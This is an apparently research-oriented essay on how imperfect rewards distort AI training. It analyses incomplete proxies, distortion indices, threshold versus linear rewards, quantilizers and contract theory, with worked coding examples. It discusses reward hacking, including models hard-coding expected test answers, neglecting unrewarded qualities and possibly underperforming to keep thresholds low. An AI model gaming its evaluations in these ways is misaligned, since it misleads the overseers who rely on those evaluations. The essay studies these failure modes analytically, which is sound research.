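In the full content-recommendation example, people care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents limits such as users' attention. The proxy contains only ad revenue and engagement quality. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated optimising it, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The same eventual loss occurred whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

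A small calculation shows why utility rises and then falls. Suppose no attribute can go below 0 and the proxy is the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality. These two start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being start at 6 each, so utility is 16. The squares add up to 80, which is below the limit of 100, so the robot can raise ad revenue and engagement quality to about 3.7 each without lowering anything else. Utility is then about 19.5, close to the maximum of 20. After that, the robot can increase the proxy only by reducing diversity or well-being. The proxy reaches its maximum when ad revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0, which leaves utility at about 14.1.

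In this case people end up worse off than they started. But if diversity and well-being had started at 4 instead of 6, utility would have risen from 12 to the same 14.1, even though the robot would still have neglected both completely.

Theorem 2 gives a condition for large losses. For every level of utility u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have utility of at least u must be *compact* when the lower limits on the attributes are ignored. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall forever while the others compensate well enough to keep utility above u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when, for every incomplete proxy and every level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy brings utility down to that level or below if a missing attribute can fall far enough.

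The proof of the harmful direction resembles that of Theorem 1. Among the states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy value. From that state, the robot can trade a little of an attribute missing from the proxy for a little more of a rewarded one. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than any state with utility of at least u, so if the robot keeps raising the proxy, utility must eventually fall below u.

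Neth gives an example in which the condition fails. Attributes x and y can add up to at most 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit of x the robot gives up makes room for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so people gain however far x falls. Neth also objects that the theorem depends on how low the missing attributes can go, which in practice may not be very low. Finally, he objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although optimising a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

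### How much effort moves

The robot in these theorems cares about nothing except its proxy and optimises it completely. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea to an AI agent that only partly follows its reward. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities, and each quality rises with effort at a diminishing rate. A unit of quality i is worth wᵢ to the designer. The reward depends on K of the qualities and pays rᵢ for a unit of each. The agent divides its effort as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the qualities, with these *effective weights*:

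$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the reward pays for quality } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. The rest follows the designer's values, as far as the agent has absorbed them. Wang and Huang define the *distortion index* as the effective weight divided by the true value, Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ/wᵢ. It equals 1 − λ for every unrewarded quality and is higher for every rewarded one.

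For example, the designer of a model that writes code might value correctness and readability equally, at 1 per unit. The amount of each quality is the square root of the effort put into it, and the total effort available is 10. The best division is 5 and 5, for a total value of 2√5, or about 4.47. If the reward gives 1 per unit of correctness and nothing for readability, with λ = 0.8, the effective weights are 1 for correctness and 0.2 for readability. Because of the square roots, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, which is 25 to 1. Correctness gets about 9.6 units of effort and readability about 0.4. The total value, calculated from the unrounded efforts, is about 3.72.

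The designer loses about 17% of the total, but the two qualities change very unequally. Correctness rises from 2.24 to 3.10, while readability falls from 2.24 to 0.62. The outcome depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Effort on correctness | Effort on readability | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.47 |
| 0.2 | 6.1 | 3.9 | 4.44 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4.24 |
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 3.72 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 3.16 |

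The strength of the reward has a similar effect. With λ still at 0.8, halving the reward for correctness changes the split to 9 and 1 and raises the total to 4.00. Doubling it changes the split to about 9.9 and 0.1 and lowers the total to 3.49. All these rewards are linear, so anyone comparing a linear reward with another shape could get almost any result by choosing the strength.

Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into every unrewarded quality than the designer would choose. When effort is divided optimally, moving a little from one quality to another brings no gain, so the last bit of effort must have the same weighted effect on every quality. If the agent put at least as much effort into readability as the designer would, it would need to put more into correctness than the designer would to keep these effects equal, because correctness has a higher weight relative to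 its true value. The total would then exceed the budget. The same reasoning works for any number of qualities.

The proof is sound if the reward covers at least one quality and every quality gets some effort under both divisions. Wang and Huang state their conclusion without these conditions, and it can fail when they are not met. If the reward covers no qualities, every effective weight shrinks by the same factor and the division of effort stays the same. If correctness is so valuable that the designer would put the whole budget into it, the agent may do the same, and the designer loses nothing.

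They chose axioms that they believe no alignment researcher would deny, such as finite resources and an agent that responds to its evaluation. But the proof also needs the agent to act as if it were maximising this particular weighted sum, which is a much stronger assumption. They suggest using a method from economics to test it, by varying the agent's token budget and how many tokens each quality takes, then checking whether the agent's choices are consistent with maximising some objective. Passing that test would not show that the objective is this weighted sum.

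They also misinterpret the distortion index, claiming that the agent overinvests in a rewarded quality when D is above 1 and underinvests when D is below 1. If the reward for correctness in the coding example drops from 1 to 0.9, D is 0.92, which should mean underinvestment. Yet correctness gets about 9.5 units of effort, nearly twice the ideal 5. Whether the agent overinvests in a quality depends on how D for that quality compares with D for the others. The dividing line in this example is about 0.67, and anyone using the index to test for neglect would have to work out that line first.

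Wang and Huang assume that each tool an agent can use adds at least one quality, and that many pairs of tools add another because one tool's output may be the wrong input for the other. If every pair interacts, ten tools bring at least 55 qualities and twenty bring at least 210. A developer who adds three checks per tool covers at most 55% of the qualities with ten tools and 29% with twenty. Coverage therefore falls towards zero as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows about as fast as the number of pairs.

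Distortion does not have to grow as coverage falls, although they conclude that it must. The coding example can be extended to 100 equally valued qualities, with λ still at 0.8 and a reward that counts each quality it covers at its true value. The designer then gets 83% of the best possible total if the reward covers 50 qualities and 75% if it covers 20, but 93% if it covers only one, because a single quality with diminishing returns cannot absorb enough effort to leave the other 99 badly neglected.

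### Whether the qualities compete

Some tasks are *complementary*, meaning that effort on one makes further effort on the other easier, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains in its summary of this literature. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, C₁₂ is then negative, and the employer should pay *more* for the measured task because the unmeasured one benefits too. A model that learns to organise its code clearly may also make fewer errors. If so, a reward for correctness indirectly rewards some readability.

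Even a small spillover can greatly reduce the loss. If each unit of effort on correctness in the coding example also improves readability as much as 0.2 units of direct effort would, the best possible total is 4.74. The agent, which puts everything into correctness, reaches 4.58, so the loss is 3.5% instead of 17%. If the spillover is 0.5 units, the designer would also put everything into correctness, and the loss disappears. Wang and Huang claim that such links weaken the distortion but never remove it unless the correlation is perfect. The second case is an exception, because the loss disappears even though the correlation is imperfect, in that direct effort on readability would still improve readability.

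But the link has to hold for the quality in question and keep holding as training goes on. Clear structure might help a model pass its first few hundred tests, but the easiest way to pass the last few might be to add special cases that make the code harder to read.

The qualities may also not compete because the resource isn't scarce. A language model has no obvious budget of effort. Its response length, network capacity and number of training updates are all limited, but a readable variable name uses hardly any of them. If readability still declines, drift is a more likely explanation than crowding out. Holmstrom and Milgrom can assume in their model that effort is interchangeable between tasks, but for a language model someone has to show this for each pair of behaviours.

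The budget can also grow during training. Wang and Huang's agent uses its whole budget whatever the reward, so the reward can only distort its choices, and the best reward for two equally valued qualities would be none at all. In practice, designers train models to make them more capable. If training raised the budget in the coding example from 10 to about 14.5, the agent would again produce a total value of 4.47, even with its lopsided split, and the designer might well accept that. But readability would still be far below its original level, and it would not recover fully until the budget reached 130.

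### What the model already tends to do

A model trained on a large amount of human writing has habits before it receives any reward. It may write comments in its code because most programmers do. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for something similar in people, who enjoy work up to a point, and in teachers, who teach some higher-level thinking without a bonus. In Wang and Huang's model, the share 1 − λ represents this tendency. The table shows that crowding out does almost no harm if λ is 0.2.

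This is a strong objection, because nothing in the theory determines λ. Wang and Huang propose to estimate it by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. But reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so a model that stopped writing comments during training will probably leave them out afterwards, whether or not anyone is evaluating it. Its behaviour would then be the same in both conditions, and the estimate of λ would be close to zero despite the neglect. Comparing the trained model with its starting policy avoids this difficulty.

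The formula also assumes that the agent's own tendencies match the designer's values in exactly the right proportions. Habits learned from human writing may not match them, since plenty of human code is unreadable. A habit can also weaken during training, because even with a KL penalty, the best policy will largely drop it if doing so raises the reward enough.

### Stopping before the end

Theorem 1 describes the end of a process that real training never completes. In the content-recommendation example, stopping the robot at the right moment would have given the designer a utility of about 19.5 instead of 14.1, with diversity and well-being unchanged. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this point more generally in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, imperfect objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe.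 But they also prove, under their conditions, that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes. They add that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective.

It is hard to know how much to optimise because the measured outcome keeps improving after the true value starts to fall. Sometimes there is no good stopping point. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed proxies in a numerical example with five possible outputs. The first proxy overrates two poor outputs that are rare at the start. As optimisation proceeds, the true reward rises to about 0.666 and then falls to 0.398. The second proxy most overrates an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the beginning.

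Limiting the optimiser gives equally mixed results in that example. A method that can reach only a restricted set of policies ends with a true reward of 0.603 under the proxy that overrates rare outputs, but the same kind of method ends with about 0.042 under the proxy that overrates a common one. Stopping early therefore helps most when the model has to change its starting behaviour considerably before it finds a shortcut that the proxy rewards. A coding model that already writes a mixture of readable and unreadable programs needs to change little.

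### Rewarding everything, but in the wrong proportions

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines what can still go wrong after the obvious remedy, which is to make the reward depend on every quality that people value. The paper's *tradeoff proxy* strictly increases with every attribute people care about, as their utility does, but it may trade the attributes off at different rates.

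Optimising such a proxy leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that when the attributes have limited ranges, every point on this frontier is the single best state under some tradeoff proxy. The outcome can therefore be as bad as the worst point on the frontier, but no worse. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies increase with both, yet are highest when the agent buys the cheapest ingredients, serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

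The same happens in the coding example. If the reward is 1 for correctness and 0.1 for readability, with λ = 0.8, the effort split is about 9.3 to 0.7 and the total value is 3.90, only slightly better than the 3.72 with no reward for readability. The shortfall no longer counts as neglect by the definition used here, because better readability is now rewarded, but a person reading the code would hardly notice the difference.

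A small reward for the wrong thing can be just as harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with a final goal and an intermediate goal that is useful only for reaching the final one. The final goal has a large reward, but after reaching it the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designer adds even a small reward for being at the intermediate goal, the agent can get a higher average reward by staying there forever, much as the boat in CoastRunners kept circling its lagoon.

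These results show that harmful proxies exist, but not that designers or training are likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and expect most natural proxies to be fairly well aligned if they closely resemble human values. Estimating the risk would require knowing how often training produces each possible proxy. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, but assuming that simpler proxies are more likely could give almost any probability, depending on how one measures simplicity.

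## What changes when the reward has a threshold

Theorem 1 requires a reward that rises whenever the measured outcome rises, which a threshold reward does not. Once a model is past the threshold, shifting effort from readability to the measured outcome does not raise its reward. The proof depends on that shift raising the reward, so it fails here, and the fourth premise of the crowding-out argument fails with it.

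But the reward is also flat below the threshold, so the model can increase it only by crossing the threshold. Its effect on an unrewarded behaviour therefore depends on how far the model is from the threshold.

### Far below, just below and above

Suppose a program must pass 80% of its tests to earn the reward, and assume for now that outcomes are certain. A model whose programs pass 20% of their tests gains no reward by getting to 30%. The reward therefore doesn't encourage small improvements in correctness, and it gives the model no reason to shift a little effort from readability to correctness. The model would earn the reward if it could jump straight to 80%.

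Just below the threshold, crowding out can be worse than under a linear reward. If the threshold is 80%, a model at 78% gains the whole reward of 1 by improving two percentage points, while a linear reward with the same range would give it 0.02. If the model can gain those two points only by giving up all readability, the threshold reward favours doing so unless something else in training discourages it nearly as strongly.

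Above the threshold, the reward gives the model no reason to shift effort away from readability or towards it. Readability therefore depends on everything else that shapes the policy, such as the model's habits, the KL penalty and any other small penalties. For example, if training also penalizes length slightly, a model that is safely above the threshold gets a higher reward by leaving out its comments.

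### The coding example with a bonus

The coding example from the previous section illustrates all of this numerically. Each quality is again the square root of the effort put into it, the budget is 10, and the reward drives a share λ = 0.8 of the agent's behaviour.

Suppose the designer replaces the linear reward with a bonus b for reaching a correctness of at least T. Writing c for correctness and r for readability, the agent now maximises

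$$0.8\,b\,\mathbf{1}\{c\ge T\}+0.2\,(c+r)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad c^2+r^2\le 10$$

where the symbol **1** stands for 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Without the bonus, the agent would split its effort evenly. With it, the agent departs from the even split only as far as it must to earn the bonus, and only if the bonus is worth the loss. With b = 1, the results are:

| Reward for correctness | Correctness | Readability | Total value |
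|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.10 | 0.62 | 3.72 |
| Threshold at 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.23 | 4.47 |
| Threshold at 3.0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Threshold at 3.1 | 3.10 | 0.62 | 3.72 |
| Threshold at 3.5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |

An even split gives a correctness of about 2.24, so a threshold at that level barely reduces readability, and a lower one doesn't reduce it at all. A threshold of 3.0 takes 9 of the 10 units of effort. At 3.1 the threshold does no better than the linear reward, and at 3.16, close to the highest correctness possible with 10 units, it does worse, with a total of 3.28.

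A threshold of 3.5 would take 12.25 units of effort, so the agent cannot reach it and the bonus has no effect. The total of 4.47 looks like a success only because the agent in this example starts with its abilities. When a designer is training a model to write better code, a bonus that the model never earns does not help.

The size of the bonus hardly matters once it is large enough. Reaching a threshold of 3.0 makes the agent give up 0.47 of total value. That loss counts for only about 0.09 in the agent's own sum, so any bonus b above about 0.12 is enough to make the agent reach the threshold. Bonuses of 1 and 100 lead to the same 9-to-1 split. By contrast, doubling the linear reward cut the effort on readability from about 0.4 to 0.1. A threshold therefore protects the designer against making the reward too strong, though the designer can still set the threshold too high.

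The effect of a fixed threshold also changes as the model improves. Suppose training on other tasks raises the agent's budget while the threshold stays at 3.5. The agent keeps splitting its effort evenly, and readability climbs to almost 2.5, until the budget reaches 12.25. At that point the agent can reach the threshold, so it puts all its effort into correctness and readability drops to zero. Each extra unit of effort then goes to readability, which returns to its original 2.24 at a budget of 17.25. Under the linear reward, that recovery required a budget of 130. Neglect under a threshold can be sudden and complete but temporary, so an evaluator who checks the model only once could find almost any amount of neglect.

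These results depend on the 20% of the agent's behaviour that follows the designer's values. If λ is 1, the agent cares only about the bonus. With a threshold of 2.24, it must put about 5 units of effort into correctness and is indifferent about the other 5. If they go to readability, the total value is 4.47. If they go to correctness, it is 3.16, the same as under a linear reward. If the agent leaves them unused, it is 2.24, and even a slight aversion to effort would make the agent choose this option. Under a linear reward, an agent with the same aversion would still produce about 3.16. Replacing a linear reward with a threshold can therefore lower the total value when the agent has no inclination of its own to write readable code.

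### Buying a margin

A threshold limits how hard an agent pushes on the measured outcome if the agent can be certain of passing, because nothing beyond the threshold earns more. But the agent usually can't be certain. A language model samples its answers at random, so some of its programs are worse than others, and it may not know which tests will run.

Suppose the outcome has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ around a level μ that the agent controls. The expected reward is then the chance of passing,

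$$P(\text{pass})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-T}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. An agent that aims exactly at the threshold passes half the time. Aiming one standard deviation higher raises its chance to 84%, two raise it to 97.7%, and three to 99.9%. Every bit of extra margin raises the expected reward, so a perfect optimiser never has enough.

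Noise therefore restores the premise that the threshold had broken, because the expected reward again strictly increases with the level the agent aims for. In the coding example with λ = 1, normally distributed noise of any size leads the agent to put all 10 units of effort into correctness, as a linear reward does, and readability drops to zero.

The incentive to add margin weakens quickly, though. The first standard deviation of margin adds 34 percentage points to the chance of passing, the second adds 14, the third adds 2, and the fourth adds about 0.1. A linear reward would rise by the same amount with each one. An agent with any competing motive therefore soon stops adding margin. If λ is 0.8, the threshold is 2.24 and σ is 0.2, the agent raises correctness to about 2.69 and lets readability fall to 1.66, for a total value of 4.35. If σ is 0.5, correctness is about 2.91, readability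 is 1.25 and the total is 4.15. Both totals are below the 4.47 of the noiseless case but well above the 3.72 of the linear reward.

The chance of passing depends on σ as well as μ, so an agent can also gain by changing how much its results vary. If it aims one unit above the threshold, halving σ from 1 to 0.5 raises its chance from 84% to 97.7%. If it aims one unit below, doubling σ from 1 to 2 raises its chance from 16% to 31%. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) recounts a similar pattern in foraging animals, which tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect to find less than they need and reliable ones when they expect to find enough.

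With a very high threshold, the preference for variable results can lower the average. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses a simple method that trains a policy to imitate only those of its own attempts that scored above a threshold. In Russo's example, the policy starts by choosing at random among 100 options. One of them scores close to 0.9 almost every time. The other 99 average 0.5, with scores bunched near 0 and near 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable option passes about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%. At 0.99 the order is reversed, with about 1.5% for the reliable option and 6.4% for the volatile one. Russo found that a moderately high threshold improved the average score more than training on the score itself did, but a very high threshold lowered the average.

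Thresholds are not the only way to limit effort. A linear reward does it too, if effort is costly and has diminishing returns. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an agent that answers questions with a language model and receives a share α of the value of its answers. The quality of the answers rises with the number of tokens x and levels off at a ceiling M, and each token costs the agent c:

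$$q(x)=M\,(1-e^{-kx}),\qquad x^*=\frac1k\ln\frac{\alpha}{\tau},\qquad \tau=\frac{c}{Mk}$$

Here x* is the number of tokens that is best for the agent to spend. If its share is τ or less, it spends nothing. At a share of 2τ it spends half of the ceiling, and each further doubling of the share halves the remaining gap. A linear reward therefore also has a dead zone when it is weak, and it does not lead to unlimited effort when it is strong.

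This restrains a model in training only if the reward penalizes token use. The length penalty from *DAPO* applies only to very long responses. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to open-weight models and let simple learning algorithms choose the share, the model and the token budget. The results came close to the theory, but the algorithms only chose among settings, and the reward did not change the language models themselves.

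### Satisficing and quantilizers

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough rather than seeking the best one. An agent with a threshold reward may look like a satisficer, but the two differ once outcomes are uncertain. A satisficer has the threshold in its decision rule, so if it is content with an expected reward of 0.8, it can stop when its chance of passing reaches 84%. An agent that maximises a threshold reward would keep raising that chance to 97.7% and beyond.

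Shinriki and colleagues study an agent that is a real satisficer. It has an aspiration level S, and it values each option by the share of past trials in which it chose that option, multiplied by the option's average reward minus S. Suppose it has chosen option A 90% of the time, with an average of 0.7, and option B 10% of the time, with an average of 0.9. If S is 0.6, A is worth 0.09 and B is worth 0.03, so the agent stays with A although B has the higher average. If S is 0.95, the values are −0.225 and −0.005, so the agent tries B. When no option can reach S, the agent never settles on one, and in the simulations it lost less when it adjusted S based on what it had seen.

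A satisficer settles for less than the maximum measured outcome, so it has less reason to sacrifice anything else. But its rule does not determine which of the acceptable actions it chooses. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the objection that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, because doing so is an effective way to get a good enough result.

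The announcement introduces an alternative called a *quantilizer*, proposed by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute. A quantilizer starts from a distribution γ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random, in proportion to γ, from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. If building a maximiser is very unlikely under γ, the quantilizer will rarely do it.

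Taylor proved a limit on the harm. Restricting γ to its top fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution and each action has some hidden cost that is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,\mathrm{cost}(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a \gamma(a)\,\mathrm{cost}(a)$$

A 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost at most 10 times that of acting according to γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The bound holds for any such cost, even if nobody has thought to measure it.

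A threshold reward with a KL penalty has nearly the same optimum. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the best policy under the penalty raises the starting model's probability of every passing response by the same factor. As β, the weight of the penalty, approaches zero, so does the probability of failure, and the passing responses keep their original proportions. If 10% of the starting model's responses passed, the policy in this limit is a 0.1-quantilizer with the starting model as its base distribution γ.

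Suppose that of 100 programs from the starting model, 60 are readable and 20 pass, but only 10 of those 20 are readable. At this optimum, the policy writes readable programs 50% of the time, down from 60%. Readability would not have fallen if passing programs had been as readable as the rest. If one of the original 100 programs passed by hard-coding the expected answers, the best policy does this 5% of the time. A linear reward on an open-ended score, such as a reward model's, places no similar limit on neglect, because as β shrinks, the best policy concentrates on whichever response scores highest, however rare it was at the start.

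The bound is more useful against rare harms than against common faults. If 40% of a starting model's programs are unreadable, a bound that allows a fivefold increase rules nothing out, because five times 40% is more than 100%. The protection also weakens if the designer keeps raising the threshold. Three rounds that each keep the top 10% can make a response 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start.

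MIRI lists other weaknesses, including poor behaviour in repeated games and a strong dependence on how the designer specifies γ. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that finds the quantilizing policy in polynomial time. It remains unclear whether training a network would produce such a policy. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

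### The economic case for linear pay

Early results in the economics of pay favoured thresholds. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes the simplest case, in which output depends only on the worker's effort. The employer can get exactly the effort she wants by paying a fixed wage if output reaches the level that effort produces, and nothing otherwise.

James Mirrlees showed that a cutoff can come arbitrarily close to this ideal even when output has normally distributed noise. The employer sets the cutoff so low that a hard-working worker almost never falls below it, and punishes anyone who does very harshly. This works because extremely bad results are strong evidence of low effort. If high effort raises average output by one standard deviation, a result three standard deviations below the low-effort average is about 33 times as likely under low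 effort as under high effort.

Holmström calls this example extremely unrealistic. The worker chooses effort once, before seeing any results, whereas a salesperson with a monthly target can watch her total grow. If she is still far from the target near the end of the month, or has already reached it, she may postpone sales to get a head start on the next bonus. Suppose the target is 10 and 8 customers are ready to buy in each of two months. If she sells 8 each month, she earns no bonus, but if she persuades two of the first month's customers to wait, she sells 6 and then 10, and earns one. The firm sells 16 units either way. With a commission on each sale, she would gain nothing from the delay.

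Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, turned this into a theorem. In the version that Holmström describes, the worker sells one unit or none in each period and can adjust effort in response to everything that has happened so far. If the worker's aversion to risk does not depend on wealth, the best scheme pays the same amount for every sale, so total pay is linear in total sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the result partly to the worker's many possible strategies, which make it possible to exploit a complicated, nonlinear rule.

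Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, also arrived at linear pay, but without assuming that workers dislike risk. The employer in his model knows only some of the worker's possible actions and judges a contract by its worst possible result. Suppose she pays a third of output and knows of an action that would leave the worker with an expected 400 after his costs. He will choose another action only if it leaves him with at least as much, so his expected pay will be at least 400 whatever he does. She keeps twice what she pays him, so her expected share is at least 800.

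A threshold contract can give a much weaker guarantee than a linear one. Suppose the known action costs the worker 100 and produces either 1,000 or 2,000, with equal chance. A contract that pays him a third of output gives him 500 on average, or 400 after his costs, as in Carroll's example. If the contract instead pays 500 whenever output reaches 1,500, he expects 250, or 150 after his costs. He would abandon the known action for a costless trick that produces exactly 1,500 slightly more than 30% of the time and nothing otherwise. The employer would then make about 300 on average. If no such trick exists, however, the threshold contract is better for her, with an expected profit of 1,250 instead of 1,000.

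Carroll proves that, among contracts without a random element, some linear contract always gives the best guarantee. He draws a straight line that touches the pay curve at the employer's worst case and lies on or above it everywhere else. Paying along the line leaves the worker at least as well off and ties his pay to the employer's profit at the rate that held in the worst case. In the example, the line is the one-third share. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that whenever the best linear contract pays the worker a positive share, choosing at random between linear contracts gives a strictly better guarantee.

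In *Robust contracting with additive noise*, Carroll and Meng (2016) examine a simpler reason for relying on linear pay, which is that it gives the same incentive at every point. Their worker learns how lucky he has been before deciding how hard to work. Under a threshold, he may give up after bad luck and coast after good luck.

In management, *Paying People to Lie* (Jensen, 2003) argued that paying people according to how their results compare with a target destroys value in two ways. People lie when they negotiate the target, which deprives the company of the honest information it needs for planning, and they game the results afterwards. *Corporate budgeting is broken* describes the typical executive scheme, in which a bonus starts at a hurdle, rises with performance and stops at a cap. Jensen wanted to replace such schemes with pay that rises linearly with performance, so that managers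 would have no reason to care whether they met a target.

These arguments support linear pay for output that the employer values and can measure, but they have much less bearing on neglect. Carroll's guarantee works because the employer's profit is the output minus the wage, so when the wage is a fixed share of output, anything the worker does to raise it also raises the profit. If the employer also wants readable code and the output measure leaves readability out, paying a third of measured output still guarantees her a certain amount of that output, but it doesn't guarantee any readability.

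The theory also balances two concerns that don't arise when training a model. Wages cost the employer money, and variable pay exposes the worker to risk, whereas a reward costs the designer nothing and the algorithm maximises its average without regard to risk. Holmström notes that if a worker doesn't mind risk, the ideal contract lets the worker keep the whole output and pay the employer a fixed fee. Similarly, a designer who cared only about the measured outcome could use that outcome unchanged as the reward. A threshold becomes attractive when the designer also cares about something the measure leaves out.

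### What people do when they face a target

Holmström cites the economist Paul Oyer's 1998 study of fiscal-year ends as evidence that people commonly game the timing of sales. Oyer compared manufacturers whose fiscal years end in different months to separate the effect of the bonus year from seasonal demand. Sales tended to be higher at the end of a firm's fiscal year and lower at the start of the next. One would expect this pattern if salespeople and executives shifted sales between fiscal years to reach annual targets, although Oyer inferred their motives from the sales pattern.

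In Chicago's schools, Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach (2010) found a pattern closer to the three regions. The reforms they studied held schools accountable for the number of pupils who reached a proficiency mark. Compared with earlier pupils who had started at similar levels, pupils in the middle of the range scored higher in reading and mathematics, but the weakest pupils did not. The results suggested that teachers had shifted their attention towards pupils near the mark.

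Targets have also led to fraud, as Holmström recounts. At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers under increasingly tight sales goals opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank an estimated $2.6 million and cost it $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, investigators found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 competency test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Neither case includes a comparison with linear pay, and a commission on each new account would also have rewarded false ones. The cases are better evidence of the danger of strongly rewarding a measure that people can falsify than of the danger of thresholds.

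The behaviour in Oyer's study has a counterpart in only some kinds of training. A language model that gives one answer for one reward has no later period to move anything into. But an agent that works through several tasks in one episode, each with its own pass mark, can gain by abandoning a task it is unlikely to pass and spending the time on another. Neal and Schanzenbach's result suggests which tasks would be neglected. Their result also resembles how problems near the pass mark can dominate a model's updates, even when no single answer involves a choice between problems.

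Lying about targets applies less easily to models, because they do not negotiate their thresholds. If the designer raises the threshold whenever the model improves, a model that optimized reward over enough future rounds of training could gain by performing below its ability. But the usual policy gradient credits an answer with the reward it earned, not with its effect on later thresholds.

People also respond to a target before they have earned the bonus, because they can read the rule and plan. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model has tried, so a trick that would earn a high reward under a threshold may never appear in training, even if an employee might think of it on the first day. The difference is smaller for a model that can work out from its prompt how its answers will be scored, since it can try the trick deliberately.

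## How the shape of a reward changes what training reinforces

A language model in training produces a range of responses, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Unlike the agents in the coding example, the model doesn't choose how to divide its effort. If the programs that pass more tests happen to be less readable, training makes readable code rarer, even if readable code takes no extra effort to write.

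### How fast an unrewarded trait changes

The size of this effect can be calculated from the best policy under a KL penalty, given earlier. The derivation below is idealised, and its result is not experimental. It assumes that training reaches the best policy for a given strength of reward, that it can raise or lower the probability of each response separately, and that the reward does not depend on the trait.

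Writing η for 1/β, so that a larger η means a stronger reward, the best policy for one prompt is

$$\pi_\eta(o)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)\,e^{\eta R(o)}}{Z(\eta)}$$

where Z(η) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives the rate at which each response gains or loses probability as the reward gets stronger:

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\log\pi_\eta(o)=R(o)-\mathbb{E}_\eta[R]$$

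Now let z(o) be the amount of the unrewarded trait in response o, such as a program's readability. Multiplying both sides by z(o)π_η(o) and adding up over all responses gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[z]=\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z\,(R-\mathbb{E}_\eta[R])\big]=\mathrm{Cov}_\eta(z,R)$$

The average trait changes at the rate of its covariance with the reward, so it rises when responses with a high reward tend to have more of the trait and falls when they tend to have less. If the trait is the reward itself, this rate is the variance of the reward, a standard result that appears in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026).

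When training has no KL penalty, η can also stand for training time. If each small update multiplies every response's probability by e^(εR) and then rescales, n updates produce the same policy as η = nε. In a real network, however, responses share parameters, so making one more likely also changes the probabilities of others. In the idealised version, a trait that is independent of the reward never changes. Drift must therefore come from what the derivation leaves out, such as shared parameters and small samples.

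### Where the change stops

For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate p, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z,R)=p(1-p)\,(z_{\text{pass}}-z_{\text{fail}})$$

where z_pass and z_fail are the trait's averages among passing and failing responses. A stronger reward multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so these two averages keep the values they had in the starting policy. Only p changes. As p approaches 1, the overall average approaches z_pass and goes no further. This is why readability stopped at 50% in the earlier example of 100 programs.

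A linear reward on an outcome with no upper limit has no such stopping point, because some responses always score higher than the current average. If the outcome has an upper limit, the trait stops changing when it reaches its average among the top-scoring responses. Dymetman gives the corresponding limit for the policy as a whole. So if the starting model sometimes passes every test, a reward for the share of tests passed and a reward only for passing all of them lead to the same policy when they are strong enough.

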